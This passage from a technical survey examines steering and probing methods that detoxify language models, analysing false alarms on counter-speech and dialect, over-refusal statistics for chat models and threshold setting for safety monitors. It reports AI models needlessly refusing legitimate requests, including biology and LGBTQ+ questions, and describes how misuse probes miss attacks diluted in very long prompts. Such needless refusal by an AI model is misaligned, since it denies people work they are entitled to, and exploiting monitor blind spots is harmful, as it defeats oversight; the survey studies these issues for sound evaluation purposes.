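Two more methods in this family edit almost every step. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARGRE, which learns a reward for each last-layer state, with higher values for less toxic states. To get more training data from each pair of toxic and non-toxic texts, ARGRE adds states between theirs. For example, if the toxic state is at 0 along the main non-toxic direction and the non-toxic state is at 8, it adds seven states at 1, 2 and so on up to 7. The reward model, a small two-layer network, is trained to score each state higher than the one before it, so one pair yields eight comparisons. On LLaMA-7B, adding these intermediate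 states lowered ARGRE's toxicity from 26.6% to 18.1%.

During generation, ARGRE compares the state's reward r(h) with the average reward of non-toxic states, r̄. If r(h) is lower, it moves the state along the non-toxic direction d:

h ← h + (r̄ − r(h)) · d

The first step pushes a state only if its reward is below r̄. This condition is loose because r̄ is an average, so perhaps half of all non-toxic states fall below it and receive some push. The method then makes five small moves along the reward's gradient, whatever the state.

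ARGRE's results are among the strongest for this kind of edit. On Mistral-7B, it reduced toxicity from 42.8% to 18.3%, a 57% reduction, compared with 38% for subspace projection on the same prompts. The two papers' baselines differ, but both also tested DeTox, under different names, and found reductions of about 30%, so the comparison is reasonable. ARGRE's first step accounts for nearly all of the reduction, since toxicity was 19.4% without the gradient moves. On LLaMA-30B, generating 128 tokens took 8.14 seconds without ARGRE, 8.20 with the first step and 9.30 with both steps.

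The method's effect on harmless text is less clear than the paper suggests. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.52 on average across eight models, but the non-toxic training examples came from the same Wikipedia collection, so an edit that pushed a model towards encyclopaedic prose would barely raise this score. The perplexity of text generated by Mistral-7B rose much more, from 7.1 to 13.2.

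*DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) trains separate vectors for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic text. A single vector would mostly reflect the common kinds, because the training data contain 8,449 obscene comments but only 478 threats. At each step, the method picks the vector most similar to the average hidden state so far and subtracts it from the last hidden state. The table gives average toxicity scores on GPT-2 Large, the only model tested.

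| Kind of prompt | Unaltered | One vector | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The gains are largest for the two rare kinds, as Cho and colleagues predicted. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gains, because results for insults, which are common in the data, also improved a great deal. The "other" vector matters more than you would expect from their argument. Without it, overall toxicity was 0.274, worse than the 0.224 for a single general vector.

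Cho and colleagues listed the words closest to each vector. Those for identity hate are mostly names of groups, such as "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", so subtracting this vector makes the model less likely to mention those groups, even in text that isn't hateful.

DAPI leaves the state unchanged if none of the vectors has a positive similarity to the text. Removing this rule, so that DAPI edited every step, raised toxicity from 0.089 to 0.145 and perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.8 to 21.9.

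### Permanent edits against gates

DAPI's result agrees with the other direct comparisons. Singh and colleagues obtained lower toxicity and lower perplexity on Mistral-7B when a classifier decided where to project. Adding the DSAS gate improved three steering methods on all three models tested. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) uses the term "over-editing" for the harm that permanent edits do to ordinary behaviour. A gate reduces this harm, so the edit can be stronger where it is needed.

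The advantage of a gated edit depends on how many of the steps that need editing trigger the gate. If a share r of those steps trigger it, and the edit removes a share q of their toxicity, the method removes roughly r × q of the total toxicity. Projection at every step removed 38% of Mistral-7B's toxicity. To match that, a gated edit with q = 60% would have to be triggered at 63% or more of the steps that need editing.

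Toxic continuations are hardest to catch when the prompt is harmless, because little in the text so far looks toxic. The evidence for permanent edits is strongest in this case. On Mistral-7B, AurA reduced toxicity 3.2-fold for non-toxic prompts (from 0.283 to 0.088), but only 1.5-fold for toxic ones (from 0.738 to 0.486). The same pattern appeared in all seven models tested. A small, constant edit may be enough when a toxic word is only slightly likely, but too weak when the prompt makes one very likely. The DSAS and GAPS experiments do not report separate results for non-toxic prompts, so it is unclear whether a gate would keep this benefit.

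Permanent edits are also simpler to run. AurA, EigenShift and subspace projection can all be built into the stored weights, so they work with any software that runs the model and add no separate component that could fail. However, an operator who wants to relax them for one user or conversation, for example so that a moderator can have the model summarise abusive messages, must load a second copy of the weights that were edited.

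An operator could combine a weak permanent edit for all text with a strong gated edit for states that look toxic. Singh and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a weak projection (β = 0.2) to a model already edited with DeTox. On Mistral-7B, toxicity fell from 34.8% to 29.7%, and perplexity rose only from 8.9 to 9.2. They did not try a gated projection on top of DeTox.

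## False alarms on harmless text

A gate protects harmless text only if its detector recognises the text as harmless. Detectors seldom flag recipes or weather reports. Most false alarms come from text that shares words or subjects with abuse, such as a news report that quotes a threat. A method can badly damage such text while the scores that most papers report hardly change.

### Text that resembles abuse

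Some harmless text contains toxic words that the writer is not directing at anyone. Journalists and historians quote abuse, victims repeat what a harasser wrote, novelists write cruel dialogue, and people who argue against hate often restate the claim they reject. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether detectors can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. It pairs hateful statements with replies that human experts wrote to refute them. One reply repeats an old slander about Jews and greed to trace it to medieval stereotypes. The table gives error rates in per cent.

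| Detector | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 20.0 |

The margins of error are between 5 and 10 points, so the order of the first three is uncertain. Confusing use with mention seems to cause many of the errors. In a combined test on hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had separately mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of the others.

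Reclaimed slurs and dialect can be friendly or hostile depending on who says them to whom. Other harmless text only shares a subject with abuse. It may mention a minority group, as many hateful comments do, explain sexual health using words that also appear in obscene comments, or discuss suicide or violence in reply to someone in crisis.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, and text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. In the worst case, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people from the ToxiGen dataset as toxic. Only 200 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Across ToxiGen as a whole, Perspective API flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of toxic ones.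 For fiction, the paper cites an earlier study in which OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of 3,309 machine-written synopses of popular television shows.

There is less evidence on crisis support. *AERIC* warns that a monitor trained only to predict harm tends to overreact to emotionally intense but appropriate help. It does not report how often this happens.

### Words and meaning in the training data

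We can sort text by whether it contains toxic words and whether its meaning is hostile:

| | Hostile meaning | Harmless meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic words | "You're an idiot." | "He called me an idiot, so I blocked him." |
| No toxic words | "Everyone was happier before you came." | "The bus leaves at nine." |

A detector that responds only to offensive words correctly flags a direct insult and passes a bus timetable, but it also flags a victim's account of abuse and misses cruelty that is politely worded. Training may do little to correct these two errors, because the training data often contains few examples of either kind of text.

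*TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) compares collections of toxic language. It puts the share of implicit toxicity, which contains no swearwords or slurs, at 30% in one widely used set of tweets and 26% in another. A detector could also learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. In one collection of social media posts, for example, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic.

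ToxiGen has about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic, and 98.2% of all the statements contain no profanity or slurs. This makes the dataset useful for testing detectors on politely worded hate and neutral mentions of minorities, but it contains very few quoted insults.

The steering methods have the same gap. CAST's harmless examples are everyday requests, and DSAS used 32 non-toxic sentences as its control set. If one ordinary sentence in a hundred quotes an insult, a random set of 32 has a 72% chance of containing no such sentence.

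A small calculation shows how this affects a boundary between hidden states. Suppose one entry of the state is about 1 when the text contains insulting words, another is about 1 when its meaning is hostile, and both are otherwise about 0. In the training set, 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones contain insulting words. The mean states are then (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 0). Let the variance within each group be 0.1 for the word entry and 0.25 for the meaning entry, because meaning is harder to read. SASA's formula divides the difference between the means, (0.8, 1), by these variances, which gives weights in the ratio of 8 to 4. With the boundary at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and positive scores counting as toxic, the four examples score

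- direct insult, (1, 1): 4 + 2 = 6
- victim's account, (1, 0): 4 − 2 = 2
- polite cruelty, (0, 1): −4 + 2 = −2
- bus timetable, (0, 0): −4 − 2 = −6

The boundary misclassifies the victim's account and the polite cruelty, even though the hidden state records the meaning of both. It would still classify about 90% of similar comments correctly, so it would score well on held-out comments from the same source. If half the comments in each group contained insulting words, the difference between the means would be (0, 1). The word entry would then have no weight, and the boundary would classify all four examples correctly.

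### Dialect and identity, 2019 to 2021

The labels can also be wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary. At the time, Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave the dialect equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

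They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that earlier researchers had collected by searching for terms from a hate speech database. Annotators had marked only 17% of these tweets as neither hateful nor offensive. The classifier wrongly labeled 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the paper's term for the dialect associated with white users. Both rates are based on the annotators' labels. If annotators wrongly marked harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, and the classifier did the same, those errors would not count as false alarms, so the true rate for that dialect could be higher.

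An experiment with new annotators suggests that information about dialect affects whether people judge a tweet offensive. Without this information, the annotators said that 42.5% of a sample of tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the instructions named the likely dialect and explained its connection with race, the figure fell to 33.1%. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have answered more cautiously once the instructions mentioned race.

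*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) showed that such bias also affects text generation. The researchers applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium and measured the detoxified models' perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, which steers generation using a classifier on GPT-2's hidden states, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups.

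Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English tweets and white-aligned versions of the same tweets. The unaltered model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions, and under the strongest GeDi setting plotted, the ratio was almost 400. Perplexity can exaggerate this damage, because it rises enormously when a method makes a few words nearly impossible. But human raters saw a difference too, preferring GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English.

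Both studies tested models that are now obsolete, but the training data are still in use. SASA's vector comes from the same public collection of comments that Xu and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues removed comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators called toxic, while Ko and colleagues kept them for SASA and labeled them toxic. As a result, one annotator who misreads a dialect or dislikes a mention of gay people can put a harmless comment among SASA's toxic examples. The problem can also appear directly in hidden states. For example, the words nearest to DAPI's vector for identity hate are mostly names of groups.

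### Whether probes respond to words or meaning

A probe has access to everything in the hidden state, so it could in principle avoid these mistakes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes instead learn phrasing and trigger words. Their probes separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with at least 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same sources. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

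GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Next, it reworded these harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench-derived harmless requests that the probes flagged.

| Model | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
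|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.5 | 0.0 |

The probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are questions that only sound dangerous. They flagged between 5% and 21% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions absent from the training data.

These results are strong evidence that training probes this way produces poor detectors, but they don't establish Wang and colleagues' broader claim that superficial learning is inherent to probing. Wang and colleagues varied the model, layer and classifier type, but always trained on harmful requests and ordinary instructions that differed in style as well as in harm. They never trained a probe on harmless requests with harmful phrasing. Some of the substitutions were also odd. For example, they suggested that GPT-4o turn "launder money" into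 "lauder clothes", and a probe might react to nonsense for other reasons.

Evidence from another task suggests that probes can detect more than words, although misleading wording still makes them less accurate. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for and tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, while the accuracy of a classifier based on word counts fell from 83.3% to 38.6%.

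Long texts give a probe more chances to react to a single word. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that behaved like keyword extractors and flagged harmless conversations full of biological terms. A score that required consistent evidence across a passage corrected some of these errors. But most of the probes still flagged players' requests for advice on a computer game about spreading a plague.

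A probe can also learn the mistakes of the classifier that labels its training data. Wehner and Fritz trained their toxicity probes on labels from a RoBERTa classifier. If that classifier marks a quoted insult as toxic, the probe learns to do the same, and a test that uses the same classifier's labels counts the false alarm as correct.

### Tests of needless refusal

The most developed tests of false alarms measure how often chat models refuse harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several of these tests on six commercial models in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest. They refused 6.2% to 32.8% on the hard subset of OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless requests that look unsafe, and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer collection. A good score on XSTest therefore no longer shows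 that a model handles borderline requests well.

Current models answer nearly all the harmless XSTest prompts, while simple probes on the hidden states of older models flagged around half of them. Telling these prompts from harmful ones is evidently possible, and much of the failure must come from how researchers train the probes.

Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the OR-Bench prompts, and a separate classifier run by the provider blocked another 17.4%. Counting only the model's own refusals would miss nearly three quarters of the unanswered requests. A hidden-state monitor that stops the output would add false alarms in the same way as the classifier.

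Needless refusal is also more common in some subjects than in others. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that three leading models refused more than half of a set of requests about biological research that were designed to be legitimate. GPT-5.5, one of the three, refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not depend on risk alone. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that among 29 sensitive survey questions, models refused those on LGBTQ+ topics most often, 42% of the time, compared with 22% for those on gender equality.

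An ordinary safety score does not reveal these false alarms. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless question is itself harmless text, so a safety classifier correctly labels it safe. A toxicity classifier likewise labels an evasive or garbled answer about sexual health non-toxic.

Refusal tests measure only part of toxicity steering's effect on harmless text, because a steered model may answer every request and still change the quotations or the names of groups in its answers. The closest test of a hidden-state method is the PatchBench experiment, in which CAST made models answer fewer borderline harmless prompts. The papers that introduced SASA, CAST, DSAS, GAPS and AERIC do not report separate false-alarm rates for counter-speech, reclaimed slurs or dialect.

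### SASA on actresses and actors

Ko and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's continuations of sentence openings about American actresses and American actors. They took 776 openings about each group from BOLD and had the model continue each opening 25 times. They call toxicity probability the "toxic rate."

| | Toxic rate, actresses | Toxic rate, actors | Average maximum toxicity, actresses | Average maximum toxicity, actors |
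|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.066 | 0.031 | 0.243 | 0.213 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.023 |

Before any intervention, roughly 51 openings about actresses led to toxic text, compared with 24 about actors. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and Ko and colleagues interpret it as a bias against women. Part of the gap could come from Perspective API if the classifier rates similar remarks as more toxic when they are about women.

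With SASA, the toxic rate is zero for both actresses and actors, which shows that SASA removed the measured toxicity equally well for both groups. But the toxic rate does not measure false alarms. More than 93% of the openings about actresses produced no toxic text even without SASA. SASA still reweighted the candidates at every step of those continuations, and the experiment did not measure how this affected them. If SASA had steered the model away from mentioning a scandal, a role or an illness in an actress's life, the toxic rate would still be zero. A better test would measure perplexity on real, harmless sentences about actresses and actors, as Xu and colleagues did for dialects.

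Some of SASA's published outputs show this problem. In one news-style prompt, gang members "shouted threats such as", and the model completes the sentence with two obscene phrases. Ko and colleagues list this as a failure because Perspective API rates it as toxic, although any accurate report of such threats would have to include something similar. In another prompt, a musician apologises for having been a "total" something, and the model adds a mild insult. Ko and colleagues concede that the toxicity of this output is debatable.

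### How averages hide the damage

The limits used in the DSAS and GAPS experiments allow perplexity on Wikipedia text to rise by 5%, which corresponds to an average drop of 0.049 in the natural log probability of each token. If only 1% of the tokens are affected, their average drop can reach 4.9, so perplexity on those tokens can rise about 130-fold without exceeding the limit. PPLM raised perplexity 4.3-fold on mentions of minorities. A rise that large would stay within the limit if such text made up no more than about 3% of the tokens and the rest were unaffected.

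MMLU is even less sensitive, because a damaged model could pick the right answer to a question about the history of racism and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph about it.

Averages such as Wikipedia perplexity are less informative about a gated edit, because it changes only the text that triggers the gate. An edit applied at every step also disturbs encyclopaedia sentences, so some of its harm shows up in Wikipedia perplexity. A gate that fires on every mention of Islam in casual conversation might leave nearly all Wikipedia sentences unchanged. It would then score better than a permanent edit, even if it did more harm to people who write about Islam.

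### Borderline examples in training

The most direct fix is to add victims' accounts, counter-speech and similar text to the harmless examples. In DSAS, they can go in the control set, which the gate is trained to leave unchanged. In the earlier calculation, balancing the words between the two groups eliminated the error.

Experiments on text classifiers support this approach. When Hartvigsen and colleagues trained existing classifiers further on ToxiGen, performance on three collections of human-written text improved by 7% to 19%. Unlike those classifiers, however, a linear probe can't learn new features and can only use what the model already represents along some direction. If use and mention overlap in the hidden states, balanced training would push the probe's scores for both toward the middle, and it would miss more real abuse.

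The examples also have to be used when setting the detector's direction. In PatchBench, the researchers used borderline prompts only to choose CAST's threshold, and the false alarms remained. The earlier calculation shows why changing the threshold isn't enough. The victim's account scores 2, so the threshold would have to rise above 2 to avoid flagging it. The polite cruelty, at −2, would then be even further below the threshold.

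The best layer to read may also depend on whether the harmless examples are borderline. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on two models. Accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers with easy harmless examples and much later with borderline ones, which suggests that the models need more layers to process meaning than to detect surface cues. CAST's search covered only the first half of the layers and used easy examples, so it may have favoured layers where surface cues dominate.

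Small training sets limit this approach. With 32 control sentences, DSAS would have three or four for each kind of harmless text described here. Its probe also uses only the five directions in which the training examples vary most, and these may not capture the difference between quoting an insult and insulting someone.

### A separate score for safe content

Another remedy is a support score like AERIC's, which counts as evidence against an alarm. A message that discusses suicide in order to help someone could score high for both hazard and support, and the two scores would partly cancel.

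The support score improved detection much more on Harmful Advice than on DiaSafety, but neither test measured false alarms on crisis conversations. A reply that encourages self-harm in a warm tone may get a high support score and escape detection.

The support score helps only with the kinds of safe text in its training data. *AERIC* describes training examples of advice and de-escalation, which would help little with reclaimed slurs or fiction.

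### Weaker actions for uncertain cases

A method can also limit the harm false alarms do when they happen. DSAS scales the strength of its steering with the probe's estimate. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers towards a refusal combined with a constructive alternative, so a user with a harmless request might still get something useful.

Scaling helps only if the detector's wrong predictions have low confidence, and a detector that relies on surface cues often makes wrong predictions with high confidence. In the earlier calculation, the victim's account has a score of 2, or an estimated 88% probability of toxicity. A graded gate would therefore steer it at 88% of full strength, almost as strongly as it would steer a direct insult.

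Having a full model check the probe's alarms would be more useful. When Wang and colleagues asked the same families of models whether a request was harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on every set tried, including HarmBench, where probes trained on other data had failed. They did not test the models this way on the harmless rewritten requests or XSTest, so it is unclear how much this check would reduce false alarms. The GPT-4 results on counter-speech suggest that some would remain. But running the full model only after a probe raises an alarm would avoid most of the computation needed to run it all the time.

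After a false alarm, steering the model toward milder wording can sometimes do more harm than blocking the request. For example, a historian might ask for a summary of a racist speech. If the monitor blocks the request, the historian knows that something went wrong and can try another tool. If steering softens the quotations instead, the summary looks complete but misrepresents what the speaker said. Blocking may therefore be safer when the text quotes abuse, but in casual conversation a slight change of wording usually does less harm.

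## How thresholds are set and what they imply at realistic base rates

The number of false alarms depends on where the developers set a detector's threshold and on how much of the text is harmless. The five methods set it in five different ways:

| Method | When it acts | What sets the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| SASA | At every step | There is no trigger |
| CAST | When the prompt's score passes a threshold | The best F1 score on training prompts, half of them harmful |
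| DSAS | On every token, in proportion to the probe's estimate | There is no cut-off |
| GAPS | When a neuron's value is likelier in toxic text than in non-toxic text | The assumption that both kinds of text are equally common |
| AERIC | When the smoothed score reaches a threshold | The most harmful replies caught within 16 tokens, with alarms on at most 10% of safe replies |

Only AERIC's rule limits false alarms directly. None of the five accounts for how serious each kind of error is or how common toxic text is in actual use, although the best threshold depends on both.

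### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a detector estimates that a text is toxic with probability p. If the system intervenes, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_false. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_miss. Intervening has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) · C_false < p · C_miss, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

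The threshold is 0.5 when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.1 when a miss is nine times as bad.

The threshold depends on the action the system takes. Suppose an operator rates a missed insult at 10 units of harm. Cutting off a harmless reply might also do 10 units of harm, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Steering the model to reword a harmless sentence might do only 1, which gives 1/11, or 0.09. If steering prevents only half of the insults, though, it avoids an average of 5 units per insult instead of 10, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or 0.17. A system that can both steer and stop the output therefore needs two thresholds, even with a single detector.

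CAST's search for the best F1 also implies a relative weight for false positives and false negatives. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of prompts that trigger the gate plus the number of harmful prompts. If the gate fires on one more prompt, which is harmful with probability p, the denominator grows by 1 and the numerator grows by 2p on average. F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold, expressed as a probability, is half the best F1.

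If the best F1 is 0.90, the gate fires when the probability of toxicity exceeds 0.45, which suits an operator who considers a miss 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The CAST gates that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted for toxicity had F1 scores of only 0.70 to 0.73. At 0.70, the threshold would be 0.35, which suits an operator who considers a miss 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing the threshold to maximize F1 therefore makes the gate intervene more readily when the detector is worse, even though the costs are the same.

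### Allowing for how rare toxic text is

A probe's estimate also depends on the mix of text in its training data, which is often half toxic. Bayes' rule separates this mix from the evidence in the hidden state:

odds that the text is toxic = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the hidden state is in toxic text than in non-toxic text. The prior odds are the odds that the text is toxic before anyone looks at the state. If the two kinds of text are equally common, a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If one context in ten is toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same state gives odds of 0.44 to 1, or a probability of 31%. If one context in 100 is toxic, the probability is 4%.

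Fereidouni and colleagues assume in GAPS that toxic and non-toxic contexts are equally likely. If one context in ten is toxic and both kinds of error are equally bad, GAPS should steer a neuron only where the toxic curve is at least nine times as high as the non-toxic one. For the example neuron in the section on GAPS, this would raise the threshold above which GAPS steers from 0.62 to 1.21. GAPS would then steer 0.8% of non-toxic values instead of 11%, and 42% of toxic values instead of 66%.

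DSAS has no threshold, but its gate's calibration still depends on how much of the text is toxic. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate and tested its calibration on text that was half toxic, so the good calibration they found applies to that mix. To correct the gate for text that is one-tenth toxic, an operator would subtract the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, from z, the sigmoid's input. A gate of 0.05 on a harmless-looking state would fall to 0.006, and a gate of 0.9 on a toxic-looking state would fall to 0.5. The toxic-looking state would then receive about 86 times as much steering as the harmless-looking one, up from 18 times, and the operator could raise α to make up for the weaker steering overall.

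The team tried something similar by changing the weight of each class when training the probe. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this gave no better trade-off between toxicity and damage than changing the steering strength. They compared the two adjustments as alternatives, so combining a corrected gate with a higher strength could still do better.

SASA puts its boundary halfway between the toxic and non-toxic means, which also assumes that the two classes are equally common, although only 30% of its training comments count as toxic. Using the actual proportions would move the boundary closer to the toxic mean. The classifier therefore isn't Bayes optimal for its own training data, even if the Gaussian assumption holds. However, the boundary's position doesn't matter in SASA because the method has no gate.

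### What CAST's error rates mean in use

When harmful requests are rare, most of a model's refusals can be wrong even if it seldom refuses harmless requests. Lee and colleagues found that Hermes 2 Pro with CAST refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, though the real share depends on the product and its users. The model would refuse about 83 harmful requests and 238 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of its refusals would be correct.

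The unaltered model already refused 1.0% of harmless prompts, which accounts for 99 of the 238 wrong refusals. CAST adds the other 139, along with 64 correct refusals. The share of refusals that are correct still rises from 16% to 26%, because the unaltered model refused so few harmful requests. Constant steering would be far worse, with 98 correct refusals and 9,088 wrong ones.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar pattern. A model refused 6.0% of one set of safe prompts without steering, 9.1% when the researchers steered it only on prompts classified as unsafe, and 68.4% with constant steering. About two thirds of the refusals in the second case were therefore not due to steering.

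The share of refusals that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If one request in ten were harmful, 79% of Hermes 2 Pro's refusals under CAST would be correct. If one in 1,000 were harmful, only 3% would be. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, because the 2.4% comes from 12 refusals in 500 harmless prompts. The true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 4.2%, which would make between 17% and 41% of refusals correct. The prompts were also easy, so harmless requests that resemble abuse would probably lower the share.

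A limit of 10% false alarms, as in the AERIC tests, is very loose by this standard. At that limit, even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful replies in 10,000 would also flag 990 safe ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. That could be acceptable if each alarm triggered a second check, but not if the alarm stopped the reply.

### Testing every token

CAST tests each prompt once, but a monitor that tests every token has many more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless tokens. If the tokens were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 500-token reply would be

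1 − 0.999^500 = 0.39

To keep the rate for whole replies at 1%, the monitor could fire on only about one harmless token in 50,000.

False alarms tend to come in runs rather than independently, because neighbouring hidden states share almost all of their context. If an average run lasts ten tokens, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token means that a new run starts about once in 10,000 tokens, so only about 5% of 500-token replies would contain a false alarm. If every token in a reply gave the same result, the rate for whole replies would be 0.1%.

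The false-alarm rate for whole replies depends on how alarms cluster, so developers have to measure it. They can run the detector over complete harmless replies, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these scores exceeds it. With 1,000 replies and a limit of 1%, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score. *AERIC* uses this kind of calibration, since its limit applies to the share of safe replies that trigger an alarm, not the share of tokens. The calibration replies should be about as long as the replies the model will produce in use, because longer replies have more chances to trigger a false alarm.

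Whole-reply calibration matters most when an alarm stops the output. When an alarm only triggers steering, each false alarm does less damage, but frequent ones still add up. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports an extreme case on medical questions. A probe estimated the probability that the model would answer correctly, and a gate steered the model when that estimate fell below a threshold. The estimate was below 0.5 at more than 93% of intermediate tokens, so a gate set at 0.5 steered almost everywhere. With a threshold of 0.3, it still steered 61% of tokens, and accuracy hardly changed.

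### Probes in a deployed system

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports false-alarm rates for Google DeepMind probes that read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The paper also cites 2026 work from Anthropic as evidence that probes are a promising way to detect misuse and need little compute. Both lines of work target dangerous information rather than toxic language, so their error rates don't apply to insults or hate, but the problem of setting a threshold is the same.

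Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, how bad they imply a single error is depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 99 times as many errors as a miss rate of 1%. The 50-to-5 weighting then implies that one missed attack is about as bad as ten false alarms.

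The weight of 2 did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. Harmless security questions appeared only in the training and test data.

The table compares the probe the team selected with two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Error | Selected probe | Linear probe, plain average | Linear probe, moving average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
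|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, ordinary very long prompts | 1.2 | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| False alarms, short security questions | 6.7 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| False alarms, security conversations | 11.5 | 8.2 | 75.4 | 19.7 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 3.0 | 99.1 | 1.7 | 6.1 |

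The very long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that takes a plain average over so much text misses nearly all attacks because the rest of the text dilutes them. The moving-average probe uses the highest value its average reaches anywhere in the prompt, so it finds the attacks but has far more chances to raise a false alarm. AERIC's alarm has the same form, which suggests its false-alarm rate would also rise on long replies.

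The rise from 1.0% to 13.6% also shows the effect of correlation. If the short prompts had 10,000 tokens and separate stretches of text were independent, a prompt 90 times as long would raise the rate to about 60%. The selected probe avoids most of the increase. It computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, using weights learned in training, and takes the highest average.

At its error rates on short prompts, the selected probe would raise about 91 correct alarms and 69 false ones in 10,000 requests that included 100 attacks. With only 10 attacks, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 70 false ones. False alarms would increase if many users asked about security.

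The team also tested a system with two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

### MERA and the option not to steer

An accurate detector can still trigger an intervention that does no good. MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention) therefore sets its threshold by measuring the effect of steering, and does not steer unless the measurements show a gain. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERA to correct wrong answers on classification and multiple-choice tasks.

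A linear probe w estimates the model's error from the hidden state h. The error is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the estimate w·h is above a threshold α, MERA makes the smallest change that brings it down to α:

h ← h − ((w·h − α) / ‖w‖²) · w

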